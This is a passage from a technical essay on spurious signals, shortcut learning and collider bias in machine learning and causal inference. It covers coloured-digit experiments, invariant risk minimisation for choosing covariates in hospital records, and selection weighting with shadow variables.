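He and colleagues also tested a popular method for improving such models, training them to match each recording with a written profile of the person who made it. *RespiraMFM* (2026), a respiratory model that uses the UK data among others, begins its training this way. For comparison, He and colleagues also trained models with each recording paired with the profile of a different person of the same sex and infection status. Training on the correct profiles generally made the models better at identifying whose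 profile belonged to a recording. But across three models and four datasets, the AUC for disease was higher with the correct profiles in five cases and lower in seven, and none of the differences was statistically clear. The intervals were wide enough that a modest benefit is still possible.

The most promising remedy, short of formally modelling who enrols (a later case covers an attempt at this), is to recruit differently. *Separating Voice from Age in COPD Screening* (2026), on a chronic lung disease, notes that differences between people are the main source of confounding when researchers compare patients with healthy volunteers. Following the same patients over time largely removes this problem, because a person's accent and sex stay the same.

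Researchers can also enrol everyone with suspicious symptoms before anyone knows their test results. *Diagnostic accuracy of artificial intelligence for tuberculosis detection from cough sounds*, a review, lists one study of 2,143 outpatients in seven countries who all had suspected tuberculosis, alongside others that included healthy people. If enrolment depends only on recorded symptoms, infected and uninfected people with the same symptoms are equally likely to take part. The enrolment ratio is then 1 at every combination of symptoms, and the network has to distinguish the disease from other illnesses.

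## Coloured digits: why training favours the easier of two associated signals

The COVID-19 recordings contained several signals that were correlated with infection, including general hoarseness and perhaps some trace of how a person had joined the study. A causal graph can show why such signals are associated with the label, but not which of them a network will use, because that depends on the training procedure.

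Darlow, Jastrzębski and Storkey (2020), in *Latent Adversarial Debiasing*, studied the extreme case, in which a spurious signal matches the label in every training image. Their introductory example is about pets. People tend to photograph dogs on walks and cats on the sofa, although both animals spend time indoors and outdoors. The graph is

$$\text{label} \leftarrow \text{animal} \rightarrow \text{selection} \leftarrow \text{surroundings}, \qquad \text{animal} \rightarrow \text{image} \leftarrow \text{surroundings}.$$

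The collider that links animal to surroundings in the dataset is selection, meaning that somebody took the photograph and kept it. Darlow and colleagues call the surroundings a "confounding signal", but "spurious signal" fits better because nothing in the graph causes both the surroundings and the label.

The experiments used MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, and gave each of the ten digits its own colour. Colouring the images at random and keeping only the one in ten whose colour matched the digit would give the same result.

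### The one-pixel experiment

A simpler experiment shows the network switching from one signal to the other. Darlow and colleagues left the digits uncoloured but set one pixel in the top row of each training image to a fixed value, choosing the pixel's position according to the digit. A network could classify the training images by the shapes of the digits or by which of the ten pixels was set.

During training, the researchers tracked how strongly the loss $L$ responded to small changes in each part of the image:

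$$\text{gradient ratio} = \frac{\lVert \partial L / \partial\, \text{rest of the image} \rVert}{\lVert \partial L / \partial\, \text{code pixels} \rVert}.$$

The ratio started above 1, meaning the loss was more sensitive to the rest of the image than to the code pixels. After about 230 training steps it fell below 1, as the loss became more sensitive to the code pixels. The trained network did no better than chance on test images.

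Cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, helps explain this. An example's influence on the weights is roughly proportional to the total probability the network assigns to wrong answers. That probability is 0.9 at the start, when the network assigns all ten digits equal probability, and 0.01 once it assigns 0.99 to the right one. If the code pixels let the network reach high confidence early in training, little error remains for it to learn shapes from.

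Darlow and colleagues conclude that the preference for easy signals works through the gradients. Their ratio measures what the loss currently depends on, so it is better evidence that the switch happened than of why.

### Equal information, unequal difficulty

The network did not choose the spurious signal because it was more informative. In the graph, the label depends only on the digit's shape, so colour can predict the label only through its association with shape. A theorem called the data-processing inequality then gives

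$$I(\text{colour};\text{label}) \le I(\text{shape};\text{label}),$$

where $I$, the mutual information, measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about the other. If the colour always matches, the two sides are equal. Nothing in the data favours colour, so the reason for using it must be that it is easier to learn.

This argument requires that selection depend on the label only through the shape. If the label affects selection in other ways, a spurious signal can carry information that the causal one lacks. *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026) includes this in its definition of a spurious feature, which must add information about the target during training but not in later use.

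The COVID-19 recordings seem closer to that definition, because infection influenced who enrolled. If the recruitment channel was audible in the recordings, a network that used it was predicting as well as those data allowed, and training the network to look for harder signals would not have changed the fact that using the channel improved its predictions.

### Why matching and reweighting fail

Matching images on colour requires images of different digits in the same colour. If each digit has its own colour, so that every 3 is red and nothing else is, no such images exist. Reweighting changes nothing either, because with only one colour per digit, all the weights are 1. No other weights would help, since a rule based on colour and a rule based on shape agree on every training image.

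Darlow and colleagues replace overlap with an assumption that the spurious signal is the easier one to learn. Their method uses a simple network to find the easy signal and then removes it from the images:

1. They train an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then reconstructs it. Theirs describes each image with codes from a fixed vocabulary, which has 20 entries for the digits.
2. They train a simple classifier, with one hidden layer of 100 units, to predict the label from the codes. They expect it to rely on colour.
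3. They change each image's codes in small steps that make the classifier less certain, replacing the results with entries from the vocabulary so that the codes still describe a plausible image.
4. They decode the changed codes into a new image, which should show the same digit in a colour that no longer reveals the label.
5. They train a second, larger network on the new images with the original labels.

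The third step maximises the entropy of the classifier's output, $-\sum_k p_k \log p_k$, which is highest when all ten labels are equally probable. Many adversarial attacks instead push a classifier towards a wrong answer. Such an attack could give every 3 the colour of an 8 here, so colour would again predict the label.

The third dataset was CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of ten kinds of object, with a different corruption, such as fog or pixelation, for each kind. The table shows accuracy on test images in which the spurious signal no longer predicted the label.

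| Training images | Ordinary network | Latent adversarial debiasing | Earlier method, given some counterexamples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits on coloured backgrounds | 0.00% | 98.82% | 22.7% (0.1% counterexamples) |
| Coloured digits | 0.01% | 98.86% | 63.39% (0.5% counterexamples) |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10 | 12.16% | 39.93% | 31.66% (0.5% counterexamples) |

Darlow and colleagues report gains of 76, 35 and 8 percentage points over the last column. The gains over the ordinary network are 99, 99 and 28 points. The scores near zero are a little odd, since a network that used only colour would be right 10% of the time if the test colours were random. The test colours may never have matched the digits. On the original black-and-white digits, the ordinary network scored about 10%, as expected, and the corrected ones scored 95% and 98%.

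The result on photographs is much weaker. Several of the corruptions destroy detail, and the autoencoder's reconstructions were blurry. An earlier method reached 59.95% on the same task when 5% of its training images were counterexamples, so a moderate number of counterexamples can help more than the assumption that replaces them.

The number of steps in the third stage also matters, because too many would damage the digit. Darlow and colleagues used a brief search with cross-validation to choose 20 steps for the coloured backgrounds, 7 for the coloured digits and 4 for the photographs. They don't specify whether the validation images included counterexamples, without which a network that read only colour would have looked perfect in validation.

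### What networks learn first

Recent theory supports the idea that networks learn easy signals first, and shows how much counterexamples matter. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) considers inputs made of $d$ numbers, each $+1$ or $-1$. The label is $-x_1x_2$, which is $+1$ when the first two numbers differ and $-1$ when they match. The third number, $x_3$, equals the label except in a share $\lambda$ of the examples, which are the counterexamples. Neither $x_1$ nor $x_2$ alone predicts the label, so the network gains little from them until it combines them, whereas $x_3$ is useful immediately.

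They proved that if counterexamples are rare enough ($\lambda$ must shrink faster than $1/\log d$ as $d$ grows), a two-layer network ends up almost always right when $x_3$ matches the label and almost always wrong when it doesn't. This happens even when the network has enough data that it could learn the true rule if $x_3$ were absent. As in the one-pixel experiment, the network's confident predictions leave too little error for it to learn from.

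With a constant share of counterexamples, their simulated networks could learn the true rule later, in separate neurons, though they kept the shortcut as well. For a simplified model with one neuron, the true signal grows at the rate

$$R(\lambda) = 2\lambda(1-\lambda)\ln\frac{1-\lambda}{\lambda}.$$

This is 0.40 with 10% counterexamples, 0.09 with 1% and 0.014 with 0.1%. It approaches zero as the counterexamples disappear.

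The amount of data matters too. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, trained networks to tell whether a coloured digit was above or below 5. In their theory, training on $N$ images selects the rule with the lowest total $K + Nc$, where $K$ is the rule's complexity in bits and $c$ is the average number of bits needed to correct its prediction for an image. Shape therefore replaces colour when

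$$N > \frac{K_{\text{shape}} - K_{\text{colour}}}{c_{\text{colour}} - c_{\text{shape}}}.$$

If the shape rule takes 2,000 more bits to describe than the colour rule but saves half a bit per image, the predicted switch from colour to shape comes at 4,000 images. If colour always matches the label, shape saves no bits and the switch never happens. Across the experiments, the predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976, although real networks switched gradually.

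It is less clear why networks learn simple signals first. *Position* (2026), an overview of research on training, reports that networks first learn differences between the average inputs of each class and only later learn more complicated statistics. It cautions that training may actually favour patterns that occur unusually often, which tend to be simple in natural data.

### When the spurious signal is not the easy one

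Marty and colleagues also constructed a case where the assumption fails. They added a watermark, drawn from a bank of random patterns, to the edge of each image. The watermarks predicted the label better than shape did, but a network had to memorise many patterns to use them. With a moderate amount of data the networks relied on shape, and with more data they switched to the watermarks. Latent adversarial debiasing would probably do harm here, because its simple classifier would rely on shape, the third step would erase the shape, and the second network would have only the watermark to learn from.

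Even a single pixel is not always the easier signal. Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath (2026), in *To Use or not to Use Muon*, repeated the one-pixel design and then tested networks on images whose pixel and shape indicated different digits. Networks trained with stochastic gradient descent, the standard method of small downhill steps, followed the shape more often than the pixel. Those trained with Muon, a newer method that makes each update equally large in all the directions it affects, followed the pixel more often.

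When they made the pixel brighter, the order reversed and gradient descent did worse than Muon. How easy a signal is to learn therefore depends on its strength and the training method, as well as on how simple it looks to a person. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) derives a condition on strength for a simplified network, in which the spurious signal dominates early in training only if its strength, reduced to account for its imperfect correlation with the label, exceeds that of the causal signal.

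A network can also learn a signal without using it in its output. Dragutinović and colleagues could recover both the digit and the pixel from the last hidden layer with every training method they used. In an older experiment, Shah and colleagues stacked an easy digit on a harder photograph, and every network they trained ignored the photograph. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) reports a way to find networks that do use the photograph, so the data alone don't force a network to prefer the digit.

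### Generating the missing counterexamples

Another approach, counterfactual data augmentation, adds images showing how a case would have looked with one attribute changed. Strictly, producing a counterfactual image means inferring the hidden factors behind an image, changing one and recomputing the image. *To do(x) or not to do(x)* (2026) notes that many medical-imaging papers use "counterfactual" more loosely, for any synthetic change to a visual attribute that keeps the rest of the image recognisable.

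Reddy, Bachu and colleagues (2023), in *On Counterfactual Data Augmentation Under Confounding*, proved that setting either a digit's shape or its colour independently of their hidden common causes removes the association between them. Ordinary augmentation, such as pasting together patches of different images, doesn't remove it, because each piece of a red 3 stays red.

They tested this on digits whose colour and background colour both matched the label 95% of the time, and on celebrity portraits in which hair colour was associated with sex. In the test images of digits, neither colour was associated with the label.

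| Training data | Accuracy, digits | Accuracy, hair colour |
|---|---|---|
| Original images | 50.1% | 91.2% |
| Patches of different images pasted together | 32.0% | 91.1% |
| Counterexamples repeated | 57.4% | 92.6% |
| Images added from a generative adversarial network | 41.0% | 90.8% |
| Images added from a diffusion model | 73.8% | 94.7% |

The generator's quality matters, since one generator made accuracy worse. Reddy and colleagues also trained their generators on the counterexamples in the data, so this approach makes better use of a little overlap but can't work without any.

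### Brain scans with sex and age tied to the target

Pombo, Gray and colleagues (2023), in *Equitable modelling of brain imaging by counterfactual augmentation*, applied the idea to real scans from the UK Biobank. The task was to identify people in the top quarter for white matter hyperintensities, bright spots on a brain scan associated with stroke and dementia. To create a collider, the researchers took all the older men with many of these spots, then added a mixed group of men and women of all ages until this group made up 1%, 10% or 25% of the training set. Inclusion in the training set therefore depended on sex, age and the target.

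In the sample with a 10% mixed group, the correlation between sex and the target was 0.84, compared with 0.04 in the Biobank as a whole. The correlation between age and the target was 0.42. A network could therefore do well in training by recognising whether a brain belonged to an older man.

The correction was CounterSynth, a network that takes a scan and a different sex or age group and outputs a smooth deformation of the brain. Two other networks score whether the result looks real and whether it shows the requested attribute. The deformation moves tissue without changing its brightness, so the bright spots should remain. When CounterSynth altered scans to show the other sex, a separate classifier identified that sex in 96.8% of them.

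Ordinary training did worse on the collider samples than in any of the study's other experiments on hyperintensities, especially with mixed groups of 1% and 10%. Without synthetic scans, a method that concentrates training on whichever group currently has the largest error did no better than ordinary training. Adding counterfactual scans helped, and scans from CounterSynth helped more than those from two other generators. In a related experiment on predicting age, with no men in the training data, CounterSynth's scans reduced the average error for men from 5.14 to 3.89 years, while the error for women stayed at about 3.1.

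This method doesn't assume that sex is easier to learn than disease. Pombo and colleagues had trained CounterSynth on 15,000 other Biobank participants, in whom sex and the target were almost unrelated, and these outside data supplied the missing overlap. The outside data needed labels for sex and age but not for the disease, so the method could be useful for rare conditions.

It also assumes that changing sex or age leaves the signs of disease unchanged. Pombo and colleagues acknowledge that a deformation could distort the signs of a disease that alters the brain's shape, such as by shrinking certain regions. *Integrating Anatomical Priors into a Causal Diffusion Model* (2025) instead criticises methods limited to deformations for producing too little variety. A generator that could also change how tissue looks would offer more variety, but would be more likely to erase the lesions the classifier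 is supposed to find.

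## Hospital records: colliders that nobody has identified

The Utrecht group could remove tumour size from its network because it knew that size was a collider. With hospital records, researchers may not know what role each variable plays. *Invariant Representation Learning for Treatment Effect Estimation* (Shi, Veitch and Blei, 2020) describes a hypothetical researcher who wants to know whether sleeping pills affect lung disease and has records from hospitals around the world, with thousands of covariates for each patient. Some could be confounders, such as smoking, if smokers sleep badly and also damage their lungs. Others are effects of lung disease, such as using oxygen at home.

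Economists call a covariate a "bad control" if adjusting for it introduces bias. Oxygen use is an example. Patients who need oxygen have bad lungs whether or not they take sleeping pills, so comparing pill takers with non-takers only among patients who use oxygen hides much of the pills' effect. *Doubly robust identification of treatment effects from multiple environments* (De Bartolomeis, Kostin and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that adjusting for bad controls affects as many as two in three data-based political science papers with causal conclusions.

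To pick the confounders from a causal graph, an expert would have to decide for each pair of covariates whether there is an arrow between them and which way it points, and 1,000 covariates form about half a million pairs. Keeping only covariates that precede the treatment would exclude the effects of lung disease, but the records may not show when a condition began. This rule also keeps variables that predict only the treatment, which weakens overlap.

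Automatic selection can make things worse. The high-dimensional propensity score, which *Methodological Tutorial Series for Epidemiological Studies* describes, ranks covariates by an estimate of the bias each could cause if the analyst left it out:

$$\frac{p_1(R-1)+1}{p_0(R-1)+1}.$$

Here $p_1$ and $p_0$ are the shares of treated and untreated patients who have the covariate, and $R$ is the risk ratio between the covariate and the outcome. Suppose sleeping pills cause some lung disease, so 6% of pill takers and 4% of other patients use oxygen, and lung disease is 20 times as common among oxygen users. The score for oxygen use is 1.22. If 30% of pill takers and 25% of the others smoke, and smoking triples the risk of lung disease, the score for smoking is 1.07. Oxygen use, a bad control, therefore ranks above smoking, a confounder, unless somebody has already removed oxygen use from the list.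 *Modeling Versus Balancing Approaches to Addressing Instrumental Variables in Weighting* compares three newer selection and weighting methods, all of which assume that somebody has already removed the bad controls.

### What changes between two hospitals

Shi and colleagues use differences between hospitals to find out which covariates are safe to adjust for. They assume that the hospitals serve different populations and prescribe differently, but that lung disease arises from its direct causes in the same way everywhere.

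The following example adapts one from Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*. Let $T$ be 1 for patients who take sleeping pills, $C$ be 1 for smokers, $Y$ the severity of lung disease and $D$ the recorded need for oxygen:

$$Y = T + 2C + N_Y, \qquad D = Y + N_D.$$

The noise terms are normal and independent, and $N_Y$ has variance 1 at both hospitals. Hospital A records oxygen need fairly precisely, so $N_D$ has variance 1 there, compared with 4 at hospital B. At A, 80% of pill takers smoke and 20% of the others do. At B the shares are 60% and 40%. The best prediction from all three inputs is

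$$\mathbb{E}[Y \mid T, C, D] = (1-k)(T + 2C) + kD, \qquad k = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(N_Y)}{\mathrm{Var}(N_Y)+\mathrm{Var}(N_D)},$$

which makes $k$ equal to 0.5 at A and 0.2 at B.

| Inputs | Best prediction at hospital A | Best prediction at hospital B |
|---|---|---|
| Pills | $0.4 + 2.2T$ | $0.8 + 1.4T$ |
| Pills, smoking, oxygen | $0.5T + C + 0.5D$ | $0.8T + 1.6C + 0.2D$ |
| Pills, smoking | $T + 2C$ | $T + 2C$ |

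The coefficient on oxygen is 0.5 at one hospital and 0.2 at the other, and this difference also changes the coefficients on pills and smoking. Leaving out smoking makes the coefficient on pills differ between the hospitals too, because their doctors prescribe differently. Only the regression on pills and smoking is the same at both, and it gives the true effect of the pills, 1.

The hospitals have to differ in the right way, though. If both recorded oxygen need equally well and differed only in how many patients smoked, $k$ would be the same at both, and the regression with oxygen would look just as stable as the correct one.

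### The invariant risk minimisation penalty

With thousands of covariates, a researcher can't compare every possible regression. Arjovsky and colleagues instead train a network to find a representation $\Phi$ for which the same final layer is the best one at every site. Checking this exactly would require a separate optimisation for each site at every training step. Their practical version fixes the final layer as multiplication by 1 and adds a penalty:

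$$\min_\Phi \sum_e \left[ R^e(\Phi) + \lambda \left( \frac{\partial R^e(w\Phi)}{\partial w}\Big|_{w=1} \right)^2 \right].$$

$R^e$ is the prediction error at hospital $e$, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty is positive if multiplying all the predictions by a number slightly above or below 1 would reduce the error at some hospital.

In the example, an ordinary linear regression on the pooled records (with equally many patients from each hospital) gives $0.71T + 1.43C + 0.29D$. Scaling all these predictions up slightly would reduce the error at A, and scaling them down slightly would reduce the error at B, so both hospitals add to the penalty. The predictor $T + 2C$ has no penalty at either hospital.

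Shi and colleagues turned this into a method for estimating effects, called Nearly Invariant Causal Estimation (NICE):

1. Train a network $Q(T,X)$ on the records of all the hospitals to predict the outcome, with the penalty.
2. Average the differences $Q(1,X)-Q(0,X)$ over the treated patients at each hospital.

The method estimates the average effect among treated patients, which can differ between hospitals because their patients differ. The method is only "nearly" invariant because no researcher has data from every possible hospital.

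### The theorem and its assumptions

The main theorem concerns a predictor that is invariant across all valid environments. These are all the populations that somebody could create by intervening on the variables without changing the average outcome for given values of its direct causes. Shi and colleagues proved that for such a predictor

$$\mathbb{E}[Y \mid \Phi(T,X)] = \mathbb{E}[Y \mid \text{direct causes of } Y],$$

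and that step 2 then gives the true average effect among the treated.

The proof rules out two kinds of mistake. If the representation left out a direct cause, such as smoking, the average outcome for a given representation would change in a population where somebody had changed who smokes. If it included an effect of the outcome, such as oxygen, that average would also change in a population where a coin flip decides who gets oxygen, because oxygen would no longer predict lung disease. That leaves the direct causes. The ones other than the treatment block every back-door path, and none of them is an effect of the outcome.

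The representation also doesn't need variables that affect only the treatment, such as a doctor's prescribing habits. If overlap holds for the full set of covariates, it also holds for the representation.

The theorem depends on several assumptions:

- **Recorded causes.** The covariates include all direct causes of the outcome, and there is no hidden confounder.
- **No mediators.** If the pills harm the lungs by slowing breathing at night, and the records include breathing rate, the network will use it. NICE then estimates only the direct effect.
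- **Diverse hospitals.** The hospitals differ enough that a predictor which is invariant across them is also invariant across all valid environments.
- **A stable mechanism.** Arjovsky and colleagues warn that splitting data by an arbitrary variable can destroy the invariance. This could happen if patients choose a specialist lung centre because their disease is severe. Two smokers who take the same pills would then have different expected outcomes depending on where they went.

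Some covariates have features of both good and bad controls. How much a patient smokes after starting the pills, for example, might depend on the treatment and also affect the lungs. *Difference-in-differences with "bad controls"* (2026) studies such covariates in comparisons of how treated and untreated groups change over time. Including the covariate is right only if the treatment doesn't affect it, and dropping it is right only if it doesn't affect how the outcome would have developed without treatment. If neither condition holds, both choices give a biased estimate.

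### Simulated patients and speed daters

Shi and colleagues first tested NICE on linear simulations with three environments of 1,000 patients each. Every patient had five confounders and five other covariates, and the treatment effect averaged 5. NICE did as well as adjusting for all ten covariates when the other five were noise, and had a smaller error when they were effects of the outcome or colliders that treatment and outcome both influenced.

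They also compared NICE with invariant causal prediction, a causal-discovery method (one that infers causal relationships from data). It looks for covariates such that regressing the outcome on them leaves errors with the same distribution in every environment. It removed most of the bad controls, more thoroughly than NICE did, but it also discarded confounders and gave worse estimates of the effect.

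This comparison put invariant causal prediction at a disadvantage. The variance of the simulated outcome's noise was 625 times as large in one environment as in another, which violates that method's assumption about the errors, whereas NICE allows the variance to change. When invariant causal prediction selected no variables, Shi and colleagues also recorded an estimated effect of zero, although they could have used the unadjusted difference. The result shows that a cautious search for causes can be a poor way to choose an adjustment set, but it doesn't show how large the disadvantage would be if the method's assumptions held.

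The second test used real covariates from a study of speed dating among university students, with simulated treatments and yes-or-no outcomes. Shi and colleagues drew 6,000 records, sorted them by a covariate that was not a direct cause of the outcome, and cut them into three environments. They then added 20 copies of a collider equal to treatment plus outcome plus noise. Averaging their results over 12 simulation designs gives these errors in the estimated effect, in percentage points:

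| Network | Covariates | Adjusting for everything | NICE |
|---|---|---|---|
| TARNet | No bad controls | 5 | 5 |
| TARNet | Collider added | 36 | 8 |
| Dragonnet | No bad controls | 5 | 6 |
| Dragonnet | Collider added | 49 | 14 |

TARNet is similar to Dragonnet but has no output for the treatment. NICE removed most of the collider bias and did almost no harm when there was none to remove.

However, this collider was unusually strong. In one environment its noise had a standard deviation of only 0.01, so the recorded value was almost exactly the sum of treatment and outcome. Among people with a sum of 1, everyone treated has outcome 0 and everyone untreated has outcome 1, which makes the treatment look perfectly protective. The bad controls were also very similar to each other. All 20 measured the same sum, and the five effects of the outcome in the linear simulation were all noisy copies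 of it. Real records would contain many different consequences of lung disease, each varying differently between hospitals.

In a third experiment, Shi and colleagues mixed three very different environments in varying proportions. The more alike the mixtures were, the worse NICE did at removing the bad controls.

### How many hospitals it takes

Arjovsky and colleagues proved that invariance across the training sites carries over to new ones, but their proof covers only linear models and requires enough diverse sites. They tried to prove a similar result for nonlinear models but couldn't. In their experiments, however, two environments were often enough.

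Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, showed that this optimism is often unjustified. They studied a classifier whose inputs mix stable features with $d_e$ features whose relation to the label varies between sites. In the linear case, the method finds the right predictor if there are more than $d_e$ sites. With fewer, there is generally a predictor that uses the unstable features, satisfies the invariance condition at every training site and has a lower error than the right one, so training would select it. If lung disease had 300 separate consequences in the records, the method would, by a similar count, need more than 300 hospitals.

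For nonlinear models, they constructed a predictor that matches the right one on almost all the training data but behaves like an ordinarily trained network at sites that are sufficiently different. If the relation between the unstable features and the label reverses at those sites, the predictor can be wrong almost every time. This is a serious problem for forecasting at new hospitals. It should matter less for NICE, which averages over patients at the hospitals it trained on, where the constructed predictor almost always matches the right one. The linear result is a bigger problem for NICE because it applies to the training hospitals.

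The practical penalty can also fail where the ideal condition would work. Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021), in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, used two yes-or-no inputs to predict a yes-or-no label. The first input disagreed with the label 10% of the time in every environment. The second disagreed 20% of the time in one training environment, 25% in the other and 90% in the test environment. The test losses were 0.18 with the ideal condition, 0.28 with ordinary training and 0.38 with the practical penalty. Kamath and colleagues proved that this kind of failure can persist even with unlimited data and infinitely many environments. With other error rates, the practical penalty found the right predictor, and its loss was 0.375, compared with 0.985 for ordinary training.

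One reason for such failures is that the penalty imposes only one equation per hospital. The example with pills, smoking and oxygen has three coefficients and two hospitals, which generally leaves a whole curve of solutions with no penalty. Yin, Wang and Blei (2021), in *Optimization-based Causal Estimation from Heterogeneous Environments*, responded with a stricter condition. They multiply each coefficient $\alpha_j$ by the derivative of the error with respect to that coefficient, and require every product to be zero:

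$$\min_\alpha \sum_e \big\lVert \nabla R^e(\alpha) \circ \alpha \big\rVert.$$

At a single hospital, the solutions are the ordinary regressions on each subset of the inputs. The example has eight subsets, including the empty one, and the earlier table shows three of the regressions. Only $T + 2C$ and the predictor that is always zero solve the problem at both hospitals. Yin and colleagues found the same in their own example with three inputs and two environments, where the original penalty left infinitely many solutions. This reduces the number of hospitals needed, but their detailed identification results are for linear models, so networks still lack the guarantee.

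### Using the causes of the treatment instead

An unrecorded cause of lung disease, such as air pollution, can break NICE even if it doesn't confound the treatment. If pollution differs between hospitals, patients with the same recorded causes have different average outcomes, and the correct predictor no longer looks invariant. De Bartolomeis and colleagues designed a method called RAMEN to handle some of these cases. It searches for a set of covariates $S$ for which at least one of these is the same at every site:

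$$\mathbb{E}[T \mid X_S] \qquad \text{or} \qquad \mathbb{E}[Y \mid T, X_S].$$

RAMEN needs only one of two conditions to hold, and the researcher doesn't need to know which. The first is that the records contain all the causes of the treatment and doctors everywhere prescribe by the same rule. The second is the condition that NICE uses. Like NICE, RAMEN also requires overlap, diverse sites and no mediators.

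In simulations where only the prescribing rule was stable, NICE sometimes did worse than adjusting for every covariate, while RAMEN stayed accurate. De Bartolomeis and colleagues then estimated the effect of smoking during pregnancy on birth weight from 4,642 real births, using the quarter of the year as the environment:

| Adjustment | Estimated effect on birth weight |
|---|---|
| None | −275 g |
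| All 20 covariates | −158 g |
| NICE | −183 g (± 48) |
| RAMEN | −215 g (± 25) |

The ranges are standard deviations over 100 random starts of the algorithm. Earlier studies estimated a reduction of 200 to 250 grams, which favours RAMEN. But the spread for NICE overlaps that range, and it is unclear whether mothers who give birth in spring and autumn differ enough for either method to work.

An exact search over subsets also quickly becomes impossible, because twenty covariates have about a million subsets and each further covariate doubles the number. *Fundamental Computational Limits in Pursuing Invariant Causal Prediction and Invariance-Guided Regularization* (2025) notes that existing general methods all rely on some form of exhaustive search, and proposes a relaxed version that gives up some accuracy for speed. RAMEN's faster version uses gradient descent to train an on-off switch for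 each covariate, which De Bartolomeis and colleagues describe as a heuristic.

### Selecting covariates without several hospitals

Other recent methods infer part of the causal graph from which variables are independent of each other. *Local Covariate Selection for Average Causal Effect Estimation* (2026) examines only the neighbourhood of the treatment and the outcome instead of reconstructing the whole graph. It doesn't assume that the covariates precede the treatment or that the data include every common cause. *Data-Driven and Cycle-Agnostic Covariate Selection for Nonparametric Causal Effect Estimation* (2026) extends covariate selection to systems with feedback loops, such as poor sleep and poor breathing that worsen each other. It warns against the shortcut of adjusting for a variable's Markov blanket, the smallest set of variables that makes all the others uninformative about it,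 because this set can include colliders and effects of the treatment.

If an inferred graph is wrong, an adjustment set based on it can be invalid without the analyst noticing. *Selecting valid adjustment sets with uncertain causal graphs* (2025) therefore accounts for uncertainty about the graph when choosing the set.

*Which Covariates to Adjust for?* (2025) starts from several candidate sets of covariates, which might come from experts, earlier studies or causal discovery. At least one set must be valid, but the analyst doesn't have to know which. The method reweights the patients to reconcile the estimates from the different sets, and gives valid inference for the reweighted population. That population may differ from the patients the researcher cares about, and the guarantee fails if every candidate set includes a bad control or omits a confounder.

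## A pilot training programme: hidden confounding and selection together

The methods for choosing covariates from hospital records mostly assume that the records include every confounder and that the patients in them represent the population of interest. Li, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Two-Stage Shadow Inclusion Estimation*, describe a case where both assumptions fail. Aspiring pilots can join a voluntary training programme, and a researcher wants to know how much it raises their score in the final test. Those with a passion for flying are more likely to join and also prepare harder for the test. Nobody records passion, so it is a hidden confounder.

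Officers then use the paperwork, which includes age, height, weight and whether the candidate trained, to decide who takes the test. They release only scores above a certain value. The graph, leaving out the recorded covariates, is

$$\text{training} \leftarrow \text{passion} \rightarrow \text{score}, \qquad \text{training} \rightarrow \text{release} \leftarrow \text{score}.$$

Release is a collider, and an analyst who has only the released scores conditions on it. Li and colleagues assume that passion does not directly affect release, because the officers never observe passion.

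*Uncovering Bias Mechanisms in Observational Studies* (2025) gives a real example of selection by both treatment and outcome. Early analyses of the Women's Health Initiative, a large American study, suggested that hormone therapy after menopause protected women from heart disease and stroke. But many of the women on hormones had started taking them before the study, and those who had an early heart attack or stroke did not enter the treatment group, which lowered the rate of these events in that group.

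### Why a remedy for one bias leaves the other

An instrumental variable can deal with a hidden confounder. Such a variable influences the treatment, is unrelated to the confounder, and affects the outcome only through the treatment. Suppose the organisers send a reminder letter to a random half of the candidates. Those who get the letter train for 15 hours on average and score 2 points higher on average than the others, who train for 10. If every hour helps everyone equally, an hour of training adds 2 / 5 = 0.4 points, however much passion affects the score.

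This calculation needs every candidate's score, because letters are unrelated to passion among all candidates but not among those whose scores were released. Training is a collider on the path letter → training ← passion, and release depends on training, so selecting on release partly opens that path.

Correcting only for selection leaves the confounding in place. Even if an analyst recovered every missing score exactly, keen candidates would still train more, and the programme's estimated effect would include the effect of their extra preparation.

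Correcting for confounding and selection together can be difficult even when all the necessary variables are recorded. *Constructing g-computation estimators* (2025) returns to the question of whether antidepressants cause lung cancer. Smoking is a confounder, and a cardiovascular risk score is related to who completes the study. Adjusting for smoking alone leaves the selection bias, but adjusting for both at once opens a new path between the drug and the cancer. The solution is to average in stages. The analyst predicts the outcome from the drug, smoking and the risk score among people who completed the study, averages these predictions over everyone with the same drug and smoking status, and then averages over smoking.

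### Weighting by the chance of selection

Selection weights apply the idea of inverse propensity weighting to who enters the data. If $S=1$ means that a candidate's score is released, each released score counts $1/P(S=1 \mid X,T)$ times.

The weights are right if release depends only on the paperwork. If release also depends on the score, the correct weight is $1/P(S=1 \mid X,T,Y)$. An analyst can't estimate that probability directly, because $Y$ is missing for everyone with $S=0$. The COVID-19 recordings had a similar problem, since infection influenced who enrolled.

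### A shadow variable

Miao, Tchetgen Tchetgen and Geng (2015), in *Identification and Doubly Robust Estimation of Data Missing Not at Random*, studied a way around this. They call $V$ a shadow variable if everyone has a recorded value of it and

$$V \not\perp Y \mid X,T \qquad \text{and} \qquad V \perp S \mid X,T,Y.$$

In words, $V$ predicts the outcome but does not help predict selection once the outcome and the other variables are known. In one of their examples, some teachers in a survey of children's mental health did not report on their pupils, but every child had a report from a parent. The parent's report probably resembles the teacher's, but is unlikely to affect whether the teacher responds once the teacher's own view of the child is known.

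For the pilots, suppose everyone took a practice test that the officers never saw. Ignore passion for now, and let the final test be pass or fail. In this invented population, 60% of trained and 40% of untrained candidates would pass, so the true effect is 20 percentage points. Each row of the table describes 500 candidates:

| Candidates | Released passes | Released fails | Not released |
|---|---|---|---|
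| Trained, good practice test | 300 | 25 | 175 |
| Trained, poor practice test | 150 | 75 | 275 |
| Untrained, good practice test | 150 | 20 | 330 |
| Untrained, poor practice test | 50 | 40 | 410 |

Among candidates whose results were released, 82% of the trained and 77% of the untrained passed, an apparent effect of only 5 percentage points. Applying selection weights based on training and the practice test raises the estimate to 8 points.

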